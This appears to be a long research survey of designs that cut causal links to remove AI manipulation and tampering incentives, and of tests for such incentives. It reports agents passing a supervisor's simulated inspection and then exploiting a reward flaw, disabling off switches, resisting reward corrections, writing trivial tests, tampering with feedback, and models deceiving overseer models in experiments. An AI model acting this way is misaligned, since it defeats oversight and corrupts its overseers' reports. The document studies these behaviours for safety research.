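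Joe Collman pointed out that an LCDT agent would accept harmful side effects of any size, if they came through other agents, in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. For example, it might delete itself to free disk space, because it plans as if deleting itself would not change its later decisions. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not necessarily one that behaves well. An agent that would delete itself will do so in training, where developers can see it and correct it. In the running example, developers who noticed the polarisation could penalise each polarising post by more than 0.05. But they would first have to find out which posts polarise users, and a slow change in opinions might not be visible until after training.

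In another of Collman's examples, a person will press button A with probability 0.9, and the agent wants what button B does. The agent can't plan to change the person's choice, but it can swap the buttons' wires. The path from the swap to the agent's utility runs through the wiring and the outcome. The person's decision also affects the outcome, but it isn't on that path, so LCDT leaves the path intact. Similarly, a recommender could make the button that closes a post count as a click.

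Shimi answered that the agent would do this openly, because it would see no benefit in hiding it from an overseer. Collman agreed that it wouldn't try to hide the swap, but noted that it wouldn't try to reveal it either. If developers penalise every trick they notice, only the unnoticed ones will remain. Shimi accepted that LCDT doesn't address what developers should do once they catch a bad incentive.

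The links LCDT cuts also depend on which nodes are labeled as decisions, as in the recommender example. Shimi and Hubinger warn that if the agent models a human as a mechanism with no single part that counts as an agent, LCDT will allow it to deceive that human. One commenter imagined such an agent reasoning that it can't influence people, but has found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produce the results it wants. Another described a hostile agent that runs 1,000 simulations of the LCDT agent and rewards one particular action in each. If the LCDT agent thinks it may be in a simulation, it has a reason to take that action. A simple program can check the action and give the reward, so the path contains no decision node and LCDT doesn't cut it.

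### Burning a kite

Collman's most basic objection was that an agent can hardly affect anything if it affects no other agents. Suppose an LCDT agent is deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. That person can move the kite left, move it right or wave their arms angrily. If the prior probability of burning is 10%, the person has a 90% chance of having all three options in the planning model, and this can't change when the agent considers burning the kite. So in the planning model, either burning the kite has no effect, or the kite is almost certainly gone but the person is probably still flying it. Almost any action with real consequences changes what somebody can do later, so the same problem would arise nearly everywhere.

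Shimi answered that the altered diagram is consistent in its own terms, because the agent has cut the link and given the person a new distribution. Holtman agreed that a causal model always produces a score, however odd the situation. In this case it would probably predict a person miming, with a rope attached to nothing. The danger is that an agent relying on such a model chooses badly, especially if the cuts create situations unlike anything in the model's training data. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it arises only when the agent chooses an action. The agent still learns from a model with every link intact.

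Byrnes doubted that an agent could keep what it knows separate from the causal model it uses to choose, since an agent clever enough to build that model would notice that the links LCDT removes belong in it. Hubinger replied that the agent can know about the links without using them to choose. The agent also wouldn't decide to abandon LCDT, because under LCDT self-modification appears to have no effect.

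Collman then showed that the agent's choice can depend on which of two correct diagrams of the same situation it uses. Suppose again that the agent could delete itself to free memory. If an arrow runs straight from deletion to available memory, deletion looks useful. If the diagram instead includes the memory that the agent's future self will use, and treats that memory as part of the future self, LCDT cuts the arrow into it and deletion looks pointless. Collman suggested routing the effects of every action through a node that predicts other agents' options, and treating that node as part of an agent. This would remove the contradiction, but the agent would then predict that burning the kite does not damage the kite.

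### LCDT agents as simulators

Shimi and Hubinger argue that LCDT is useful for tasks that don't require influencing anyone. If an LCDT agent's task is to predict what HCH would answer, the only way it can increase its utility without going through another agent is to match HCH's answer. It can put all its effort into simulating HCH accurately, and it has no incentive to make HCH easier to predict. Similarly, a language model that followed LCDT would have no incentive to make its users more predictable. Hubinger claimed that an LCDT agent imitating a reasonably accurate model of HCH would end up aligned if HCH is aligned.

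A faithful simulator reproduces whatever it simulates, including deception, and Shimi was less confident than Hubinger that HCH would be honest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a more general version of the problem. If someone asks a predictive model for a complete solution to AI alignment from a year in the future, the model may treat a deceptive AI as the most likely author and predict what that AI would write. GPT-3.5, an older model, generated an article about AI and then named the author as "an AI writer". LCDT wouldn't prevent this problem, because the predictor isn't trying to influence anyone.

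Shimi and Hubinger also expected the simulator to be easier to understand than a network trained to behave like HCH, because it would have to model HCH explicitly. Collman saw no reason to expect this, since the agent might be a thin wrapper around an opaque function that computes HCH's answers, and LCDT doesn't require the agent to understand that function. Shimi thought a competitive agent would need a more detailed causal model, which would at least show which part represents the human.

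The simulation may also create agents. An accurate simulation of a person gives the same answers as that person, so a test for agency based on behaviour would label it an agent. If the simulator considers an adjustment that affects its answer partly through these simulated agents and partly through ordinary computation, it will count only the second effect and misjudge the result.

Hubinger called this a "real concern". An LCDT agent would try to simulate people without using any components that count as agents, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently. Collman added that an agent could create other agents by accident, and that LCDT gives it no reason to take care not to. As a partial remedy, Collman suggested numbering LCDT agents and letting each one plan to influence only those with higher numbers, but doubted that this would work.

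### Later discussion

Since 2021, researchers have mostly discussed LCDT in connection with self-fulfilling forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers an LCDT predictor as one remedy, because such a predictor would ignore its own influence on other agents. But the paper describes controlling which decision theory a model learns as extremely difficult.

Arun returned to the idea in *Recursive forecasting* in April 2026. The proposal is to get long-term forecasts from a model that optimizes only for rewards it will receive soon. Each month the model predicts its own next forecast, and only the last forecast has to match the real outcome. In Arun's example of how this could go wrong, several AI companies ask whether their rivals will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that they will speed up, and each company speeds up because of the forecast. Arun mentions LCDT models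 as a possible solution, but says they have their own problems and would need some modification.

One likely problem is the forecaster's prior over its own forecasts. Suppose the companies speed up with probability 0.9 after a forecast that they will, and with probability 0.2 after a forecast of caution. A CDT forecaster predicts a speed-up, because that forecast is right 90% of the time, while a forecast of caution is right 80% of the time. An LCDT forecaster averages over its prior. If it gives a 20% chance to forecasting a speed-up, it expects the companies to speed up with probability 0.34, so it predicts caution. If it gives that forecast a 60% chance, the probability is 0.62 and it predicts a speed-up. LCDT removes the incentive to pick the forecast that makes people more predictable, but an LCDT forecaster that expects to predict a speed-up can still help cause one.

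There is some evidence that training can change a model's views on decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 in games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate they get 1 each, and if both defect they get nothing. A lone defector gets 2 and the other copy loses 1. The training graded each answer against other answers from the same model, which favours defection whenever the answers differ. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory (CDT) is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from evidential decision theory to CDT, and two moved the other way. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what a copy will choose.

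The experiment used a deliberately simple environment and mainly measured the model's statements about decision theory. It also didn't try to teach LCDT, which would require the model to ignore causal influence it knows it has. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of their trials. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what its copies will do, even when no causal path connects them, so cutting arrows in the causal diagram would not stop it from coordinating with them.

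## Choosing which link to cut

A path-specific objective that protects opinions cuts the arrow from the post to the opinion, while LCDT cuts the last arrow into the user's decision. On a typical path through a person, the agent's output reaches the person, changes what they believe or want, and so changes a decision that affects the reward. A designer can cut this path by keeping the output from reaching anyone, making the agent plan as if the decision were fixed, calculating the reward from the person's earlier judgement, or changing which rewards train which actions.

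These arrows also carry influence that designers want to keep. If they didn't, every cut would remove the same incentive. Each cut also requires different knowledge about the person.

### Keeping the answer from its readers

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that can only answer questions. It may still gain by manipulating people through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, break this path at the first link. Usually the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the quantity in question, o is the forecast, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, a suitable reward is

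R = −I × (F − o)²

The best forecast is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. Persuading readers doesn't increase the reward, because only unread forecasts are rewarded. This design cuts a link in the real world, so the training data come from real episodes and the designers don't need a simulator of people's reactions.

In an experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error in erasures fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read them.

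The design is therefore a poor fit for questions whose answers change the outcome. It also needs questions whose answers an automatic system can check, and the oracle still has an incentive to fool that system. To learn whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, or the first will forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. A recommender can't use this design at all, since a user has to see a post to click on it.

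Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design narrows the link by limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. People read every answer, so the oracle can still gain by naming a share whose price will rise because the oracle named it.

### Holding the other agent's decision fixed

LCDT leaves open what prior an agent should have over its own action. An earlier proposal contains one answer. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's for an agent that ignores any effect of its action A on the outcome C through a chosen variable B. The agent follows some distribution d over actions and compares it with alternatives d′ using

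v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The channel B depends on the agent's actual behaviour, while the rest of the outcome depends on the alternative being evaluated. A distribution d is optimal if no alternative scores higher when B still depends on d. Such a distribution always exists if the agent can randomise. In LCDT's terms, the agent's prior has to match its actual policy.

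Taylor's example is an agent with a shutdown button:

| Action | Button afterwards | Utility if pressed | Utility if unpressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Unpressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary optimiser destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying it is never worthwhile, because the agent plans as if its choice had no effect on the button. The only optimal policy is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The agent then expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0, because somebody presses the button when it makes paperclips and nobody does when it shuts down.

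The agent also ignores useful warnings. A commenter on Taylor's post imagined a coin that determines whether someone will press the button. The agent sees the coin before choosing to make either a paperclip, which earns a reward only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which earns one only if it isn't. If the reward for a paperclip is larger, the agent makes a paperclip however the coin lands, because it plans as if the button were independent of the coin. For the same reason, it would ignore signs that people were about to shut it down.

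A reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests using a fixed distribution over actions instead, much like LCDT's prior. If that distribution represents harmless random behaviour, the agent will be confident that nobody will press the button, so it won't check the button. A later comment describes a stranger failure, in which the agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Suppose the fixed distribution gives a 90% chance that the button stays unpressed. Because an unpressed button is evidence of a winning ticket, the agent values a one-in-a-million ticket as if it had a 90% chance of winning. Taylor's formula avoids this mistake because it sets the button by intervention, which provides no evidence about the lottery.

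### Ignoring changes in how people judge the agent

People's judgements often reach an agent as corrections to its reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a terminal where operators can enter a new reward function after discovering a mistake. Suppose the agent can use a time step either to make 10 paperclips or to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000. If it plans with an accurate model, it enters the function. It would expect more reward from fighting for the terminal than from making paperclips, even with only a 1% chance of winning.

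Holtman reroutes the arrows in the planning model so that every future reward depends on the current reward function and the agent's later actions don't respond to new ones. Tampering with the terminal then means making 10 fewer paperclips for no benefit, so the agent makes paperclips instead. If the operators enter a new function, the agent adopts it at the next step and makes a new plan.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "current-reward-function optimisation" for planning with today's reward function, and shows why both changes to the arrows are necessary. In its example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing a user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

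| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses today's function, but expects its later actions to follow the new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses today's function, and plans as if its later actions will too | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The agent in the middle row has an incentive to prevent a correction to its reward function, because the correction would change its later actions and those affect how many rocks it collects. It gains nothing directly from a different reward function. Planning as if its later actions will follow the current reward function removes the path through those actions.

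The result also requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Inspection adds another path through people's decisions.

An agent that doesn't resist correction also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or to prepare for a correction it can see coming. In Holtman's model, the terminal's physical parts belong to the environment, so the agent might melt them down to make paperclips. It could also gain by coercing people or feeding false observations to its reward function. As a partial safeguard against coercion, Holtman suggests stopping the agent if its expected utility rises above a set limit, which might happen if the agent had found a way to take control. To address false observations, Everitt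 and colleagues propose calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations.

### Freezing the user's preferences

The same cut can apply to a user's preferences. The recommender scores each post with a model of the user's original opinion, whatever their opinion becomes. With opinion fixed at moderate, the scores are:

Neutral: 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45

Polarising: 0.30

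The recommender shows the neutral post and actually earns 0.44, because one user in ten becomes polarised anyway. The designers only need to know how often moderate users click on each post, not how posts change opinions. Those click rates are hard to learn, though, if almost everyone who sees the polarising post becomes polarised.

If the platform builds the model after a user has become polarised, the recommender keeps showing the polarising post, as it did with a baseline recorded too late. It has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's opinion, but it may still keep them polarised. Carroll and colleagues call this outcome lock-in. In one example, developers build a therapy chatbot's reward model while a user named Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have questioned them. Rebuilding the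 model from time to time may not help, because a locked-in user may repeat the same preferences.

A frozen model of a user's preferences can even lead an agent to reverse the user's change of mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later loses interest by chance, the system will convert him back, because it still selects content to suit his old preferences.

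### Separating an action from its own score

Designers can also leave the person's judgement alone and change which action it trains. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval, which accounts for long-term consequences, trains only the action the agent asked about.

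Suppose a supervisor gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. Under ordinary training, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to both scores. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so work keeps its advantage of 1.

The proof for policy gradients, a training method that directly adjusts the probability of each action, follows the same reasoning. Let δ(k) be the honest approval for the queried action k, c the distortion and π the policy. The average update is

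E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The second term can be split into two factors only because c doesn't depend on k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the distortion disappears on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. Physical blocks in the game store the agent's feedback, and the agent can change that feedback by pushing the blocks. The table's last column shows the reward the agent actually earned, not the reward it observed. Where a row has two figures, the first is for Q-learning, which learns a score for each action, and the second is for policy gradients.

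| Training | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from training each action on immediate approval alone, which removes any reason to prepare for later tampering. Agents trained this way still tampered when they happened to come across a block, but decoupling reduced this.

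A pretrained network supplied the approval in these experiments, so they don't show how well human supervisors would provide it. The method also fails if tampering favours some answers over others, as changes in opinion do. Suppose the platform shows a user one post and then asks whether they would click on another. If the recommender starts by showing each post half the time, the scores match those from a path-specific objective with a random baseline, so training favours the polarising post. Showing it more often polarises more users and widens the gap in scores.

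### Cutting off later rewards

MONA, a method from 2025, trains an agent on each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which cuts the path from the action to all later rewards. The agent relies on the overseer's foresight instead of learning from later consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of them with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

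In the loan experiment, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time. MONA scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, while ordinary training scored higher. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1, so the monitor didn't detect the difference. The ordinary model's summaries described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one.

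The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, agents had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but they still avoided cheating over some range of steps.

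MONA doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step, so the model in the programming task could still write a program that only lists the expected answers. In the running example, the post changes the opinion and gets the click in one step, so an agent trained with MONA alone would still choose the polarising post. An overseer could prevent this by lowering the approval it gives that post by more than 0.34, but would first have to know that the post polarises people.

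An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they judged MONA probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended more monitoring instead.

### The case against cutting

All these designs have the agent ignore at least some of its influence on people. But changing people is the purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, and Carroll and colleagues argue that a diagram can't show which changes are welcome. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The two cases have the same actions, transitions and rewards, so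 any rule based only on the formal model must treat them alike, even though many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to influence a person only if every version of the person that could result would consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. This rule permits some teaching and therapy, but it rules out nudging Diana because her tired self objects. In many cases, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

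Another approach uses people's higher-order preferences, which are their preferences about what they want. For example, Diana may want to enjoy exercise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how preferences change instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. They distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection and that leave them better able to act for themselves and protected from manipulation.

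Kanwal and Tran's evidence also counts against frozen models. People's stated preferences depend on how a question is worded. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A model frozen at one moment may therefore preserve an effect of the wording.

However, an agent can also influence higher-order preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. If its designers then asked for her endorsement, she would give it. This later endorsement lies on a path from the assistant's actions to its reward, so the diagram admits an ICI on the endorsement. Using only what Alice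 endorsed beforehand removes that path, but it keeps her higher-order preferences fixed and so risks lock-in again.

Designers can still treat some kinds of influence differently from others. The music service in the earlier example could learn from a user's growing taste for opera while ignoring changes in taste that the user never requested. This requires a separate node for each kind of change and a record of what the user agreed to before the service began to influence them.

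### Comparing the designs

The table includes path-specific objectives and LCDT for comparison.

| Design | Link cut | Information needed | Incentive removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Answer to reader | Questions with outcomes a machine can check | Persuading readers | Incentive to fool the automatic judge |
| Path-specific objective | Action to delicate state | List of delicate variables, a baseline, and usually a simulator | Using the delicate state to gain reward | Side effects, and incentives on other variables |
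| LCDT | Last arrow into each decision | Causal model with labelled decisions, and a prior | Changing anyone's decision | Incentive to change what a decision leads to |
| Taylor's rule | Action to a chosen channel | How the channel responds to the agent's real policy | Controlling the channel | Incentives on every other route to the outcome |
| Current reward function, with later corrections ignored | New reward function to reward and to later actions | Today's reward function and a predictive model | Causing or preventing corrections | Incentives to coerce people or falsify observations |
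| Frozen preferences | Changed preferences to reward | Model of the original preferences | Making users easier to please | Lock-in and other side effects |
| Decoupled approval | Action taken to its own score | Approval of actions the agent may not take | Raising all scores equally | Incentive to shift approval towards particular actions |
| MONA | Action to later rewards | Overseer's judgement of each step | Setting up later rewards | Incentive to manipulate within one step |

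## Testing whether a trained agent behaves as the graph predicts

Each of those designs removes an incentive from a diagram, but the trained system may still have it. Training may have stopped too early, the baseline may be bad, or the learning algorithm may respond to influences that the designers left out of the diagram. To find out, someone has to change the environment and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

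### Changing one link

A test has five steps:

1. State the predicted response. Before running anything, the tester writes down what the system should do after a particular change if it has the incentive, and what it should do if it doesn't.
2. Change one link in a test environment and leave everything else as it was.
3. Retrain the system in the changed environment, or re-run it if it can observe the change.
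4. Do the same with a comparison agent trained on the ordinary objective.
5. Measure how much reward the system gained through the other agent, and how much the other agent changed.

Suppose a recommender has a path-specific objective (PSO) that excludes the opinion path and uses the neutral post as its baseline. The tester changes the link from post to opinion so that the polarising post leaves only 10% of users polarised, the same share as the neutral post. An ordinary recommender should now switch to the neutral post, while the PSO recommender should keep choosing the same post as before.

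A recommender that had learned only to show the neutral post would pass this test too. The tester therefore needs a second change, to a path that the designers permit. Raising the fee for the neutral post from 0.05 to 0.20 should make the PSO recommender switch. The table gives each agent's best choice, with the score of the chosen post first:

| Test environment | Ordinary recommender | PSO recommender |
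|---|---|---|
| Original | Polarising (0.78 against 0.44) | Neutral (0.44 against 0.36) |
| Polarising post has no extra effect on opinions | Neutral (0.44 against 0.36) | Neutral (0.44 against 0.36) |
| Fee of 0.20 for the neutral post | Polarising (0.78 against 0.29) | Polarising (0.36 against 0.29) |

This recommender observes nothing before it acts, so once trained it would show the same post in every environment, and only retraining can reveal its incentives. A language model can be told about a change in its prompt, so re-running it without retraining may be enough, as in Ward and colleagues' tests of GPT-4. But the new wording may alter more than the intended link.

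To measure the reward gained through users' opinions, the tester can calculate what the same posts would earn from users whose opinions had formed under the baseline. The ordinary recommender earns 0.42 more than this, as calculated earlier, and the PSO recommender earns the same amount. To measure the change in users, the tester compares the share who end up polarised with the share under the baseline. For the ordinary recommender, 80% end up polarised, compared with 10% under the baseline. Both measurements are necessary because a recommender can change users' opinions without gaining from it, as happened with most users in the earlier variant with equal click rates.

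### What PyCID can compute

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source Python package that can help with the prediction. It takes a list of arrows, decisions and utilities and finds the variables that admit each of the four incentives. For the running example, the incentives it finds would include an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinion and another on the click.

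If it is also given probabilities, the package computes the optimal policy and the expected utility under an intervention. With the polarising post fixed, expected utility is 0.30 if every user is made moderate and 0.90 if every user is made polarised. Weighting these values by the share of users who hold each opinion after a neutral post gives the 0.36 in the table above.

In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed future work on the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* package. It included support for structural causal models, which the package would need to calculate the size of an ICI directly, and analysis of incentives for agents with several decisions or in games. The page for version 0.8.2 still describes incentive analysis only for diagrams with one decision. For games, *PyCID* finds pure and mixed Nash equilibria, which a tester could use to predict how users with their own goals would adapt.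 It can also generate random diagrams, which helps researchers look for counterexamples to a suspected rule, but it can't check whether a diagram's arrows are correct.

### When the algorithm optimises a different graph

Even a correct diagram of the environment can lead to a wrong prediction, because some learning algorithms optimise as if certain arrows were missing. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied systems whose chosen action may differ from the one that takes place, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They added one function to the standard model of repeated decisions:

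P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s if the system's policy is π. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the system before letting it act.

In the main example, a system chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it is placed in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting gives a reward of -3. Before the system acts in reality, the supervisor runs the system's policy in the simulation, and makes the system abort if the policy exploits the flaw there.

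Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this problem. Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa learn the value of each action in each state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They differ in which next action they use to value that state. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, is a black-box search that compares the total rewards of whole policies. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average undiscounted reward for this behaviour under the payoffs above.

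| Algorithm | Next action used to value a state | Option chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the system's own policy | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that really took place | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
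| Black-box search | None | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, Q-learning assigns the loss of 3 to aborting. The exploit keeps the value of 3 learned from the times it succeeded, so reality still looks like the best option. Virtual Sarsa makes the same mistake, because it estimates the value of reality from the exploit its policy would choose. Empirical Sarsa uses the abort that actually happened, so it learns to avoid reality but not to behave well there. The black-box search learns to complete the task in the simulation, which satisfies the supervisor, and then exploits the flaw in reality. It gets more reward than the average of 1.8 that an honest system would get by always choosing reality and completing the task.

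In the real environment, the policy can affect the reward through the supervisor's decision in two ways. The agent can go where the supervisor doesn't intervene, or it can pass the inspection. A black-box search can learn to do both, while Empirical Sarsa can learn only the first. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn neither, so they optimise as if the graph had no supervisor. They get the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the most desirable here because their open attempts to exploit the flaw reveal it to the supervisor.

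Ignoring interventions isn't always desirable. In another test, a system could disable its off switch to avoid interruption. In a third, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the black-box search avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the action the system chose after drinking the whisky, so that Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment. But this works only if the interference depends solely on the current state and the policy's choice in that state. Interference from a supervisor who checks the policy in a simulation doesn't meet that condition.

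The proofs behind these results assume that the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often and stores a separate value for each. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. Still, a tester should use the same training procedure as the real system, including any outer layer that selects among trained copies, because such a layer brought out hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

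### Finding the cause of a failure

If the PSO recommender shows the polarising post in the original environment and leaves 80% of its users polarised, it fails the test. The cause could be a wrong graph, an unsuitable baseline, an unstable state or imperfect training.

Imperfect training is the easiest to check. The tester scores both posts on the objective the recommender was meant to maximise. If the neutral post scores 0.44 and the polarising one 0.36, but the recommender shows the polarising post, it hasn't learned its objective. Other training runs will probably give different results, and more training may help. In the off-switch test, for example, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

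If the polarising post does score higher, the tester cuts the link from post to opinion and retrains. Suppose the designers had left out the arrow from opinion to click. The objective would then score each post by its overall click rate, 0.78 for the polarising post and 0.44 for the neutral one. Without the link, the polarising post's click rate falls to 36% and the recommender switches to the neutral post. Under a correct PSO, cutting an excluded link would not change the recommender's choice, so the switch suggests that the graph is wrong. The same switch would occur in the case Armstrong and Gorman raised, where a learned model attributes clicks caused by changed opinions to the post itself.

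With an unsuitable baseline, the recommender keeps showing the polarising post after the tester cuts the link. For example, if the baseline is a random choice of post, the recommender plans for an audience that is 45% polarised, whether or not its own posts affect opinions. It switches posts when the tester changes the baseline to 10% polarised. The tester must hold the baseline values fixed while cutting the link. Otherwise, random posts would also leave only 10% of users polarised, and the recommender's switch would look like evidence that the graph is wrong.

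If neither change affects the recommender's choice but its posts still change users, the likely cause is an unstable state, as in the variant with equal click rates.

| Cause | Choice is best for the recommender's own objective | Response to cutting post → opinion, with baseline values fixed | Response to a baseline of 10% polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong graph (missing opinion → click) | Yes | Switches to neutral | None |
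| Unsuitable baseline | Yes | None | Switches to neutral |
| Unstable state | Yes | None | None |
| Imperfect training | No | Varies between runs | Varies between runs |

Several causes can occur together. In the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, for example, some of the preference drift would have remained even with a perfect graph, baseline and training.

### Can models move each other's decisions?

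In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can change another agent's decision at all, using pairs of current models in November. In three of their five environments, one model asks an overseer model to approve something that a written policy gives the overseer grounds to reject: a data-protection proposal, code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its registered research plan. The prompt tells the first model to use persuasion, deception or coercion in some runs, and omits this instruction in the comparison runs.

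Telling the model to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 5.7 for coercion. In a diagram, persuasion and deception would act through the overseer's beliefs or preferences, and coercion through the penalties attached to the overseer's options.

Smith and colleagues assigned the instructions independently of anything the models did, so the comparison measures the effect of the instruction, but it doesn't isolate any of those paths. Although the persuasion prompt forbade fabrication, 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the comparison runs. Excluding runs that broke the instructions gives a similar effect for persuasion, 17.7 points, but the excluded runs may differ from the others in other ways. The models also mixed threats with arguments, and no overseer gave a threat as its reason for approving.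 Models told to use influence could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

The other two environments have no overseer. When two models negotiated a meeting time, the first got its preferred slot in 2.7% of the comparison runs, 36.3% of the persuasion runs and 69.7% of the deception runs. About as many persuasion runs ended with no meeting as with the first model's preferred slot. In the research environment, a model tried to steer a colleague's project in an unproductive direction. Persuasion increased the rate of substantial changes in direction by 21.4 percentage points. This environment comes closest to the second measurement in the testing procedure, because its score shows how far the other agent's project shifted, though not what the first agent gained.

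The study shows that the arrow from one model's message to another's decision can be strong. It doesn't show that training would give a model a reason to use that arrow, because the prompt supplied the goal. Finding no influence between a particular pair of models would also be weak evidence that none exists, because with 100 runs per condition in each scenario, the comparison reliably detects only effects of at least roughly 13 to 25 points.

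### Influence learned from users' feedback

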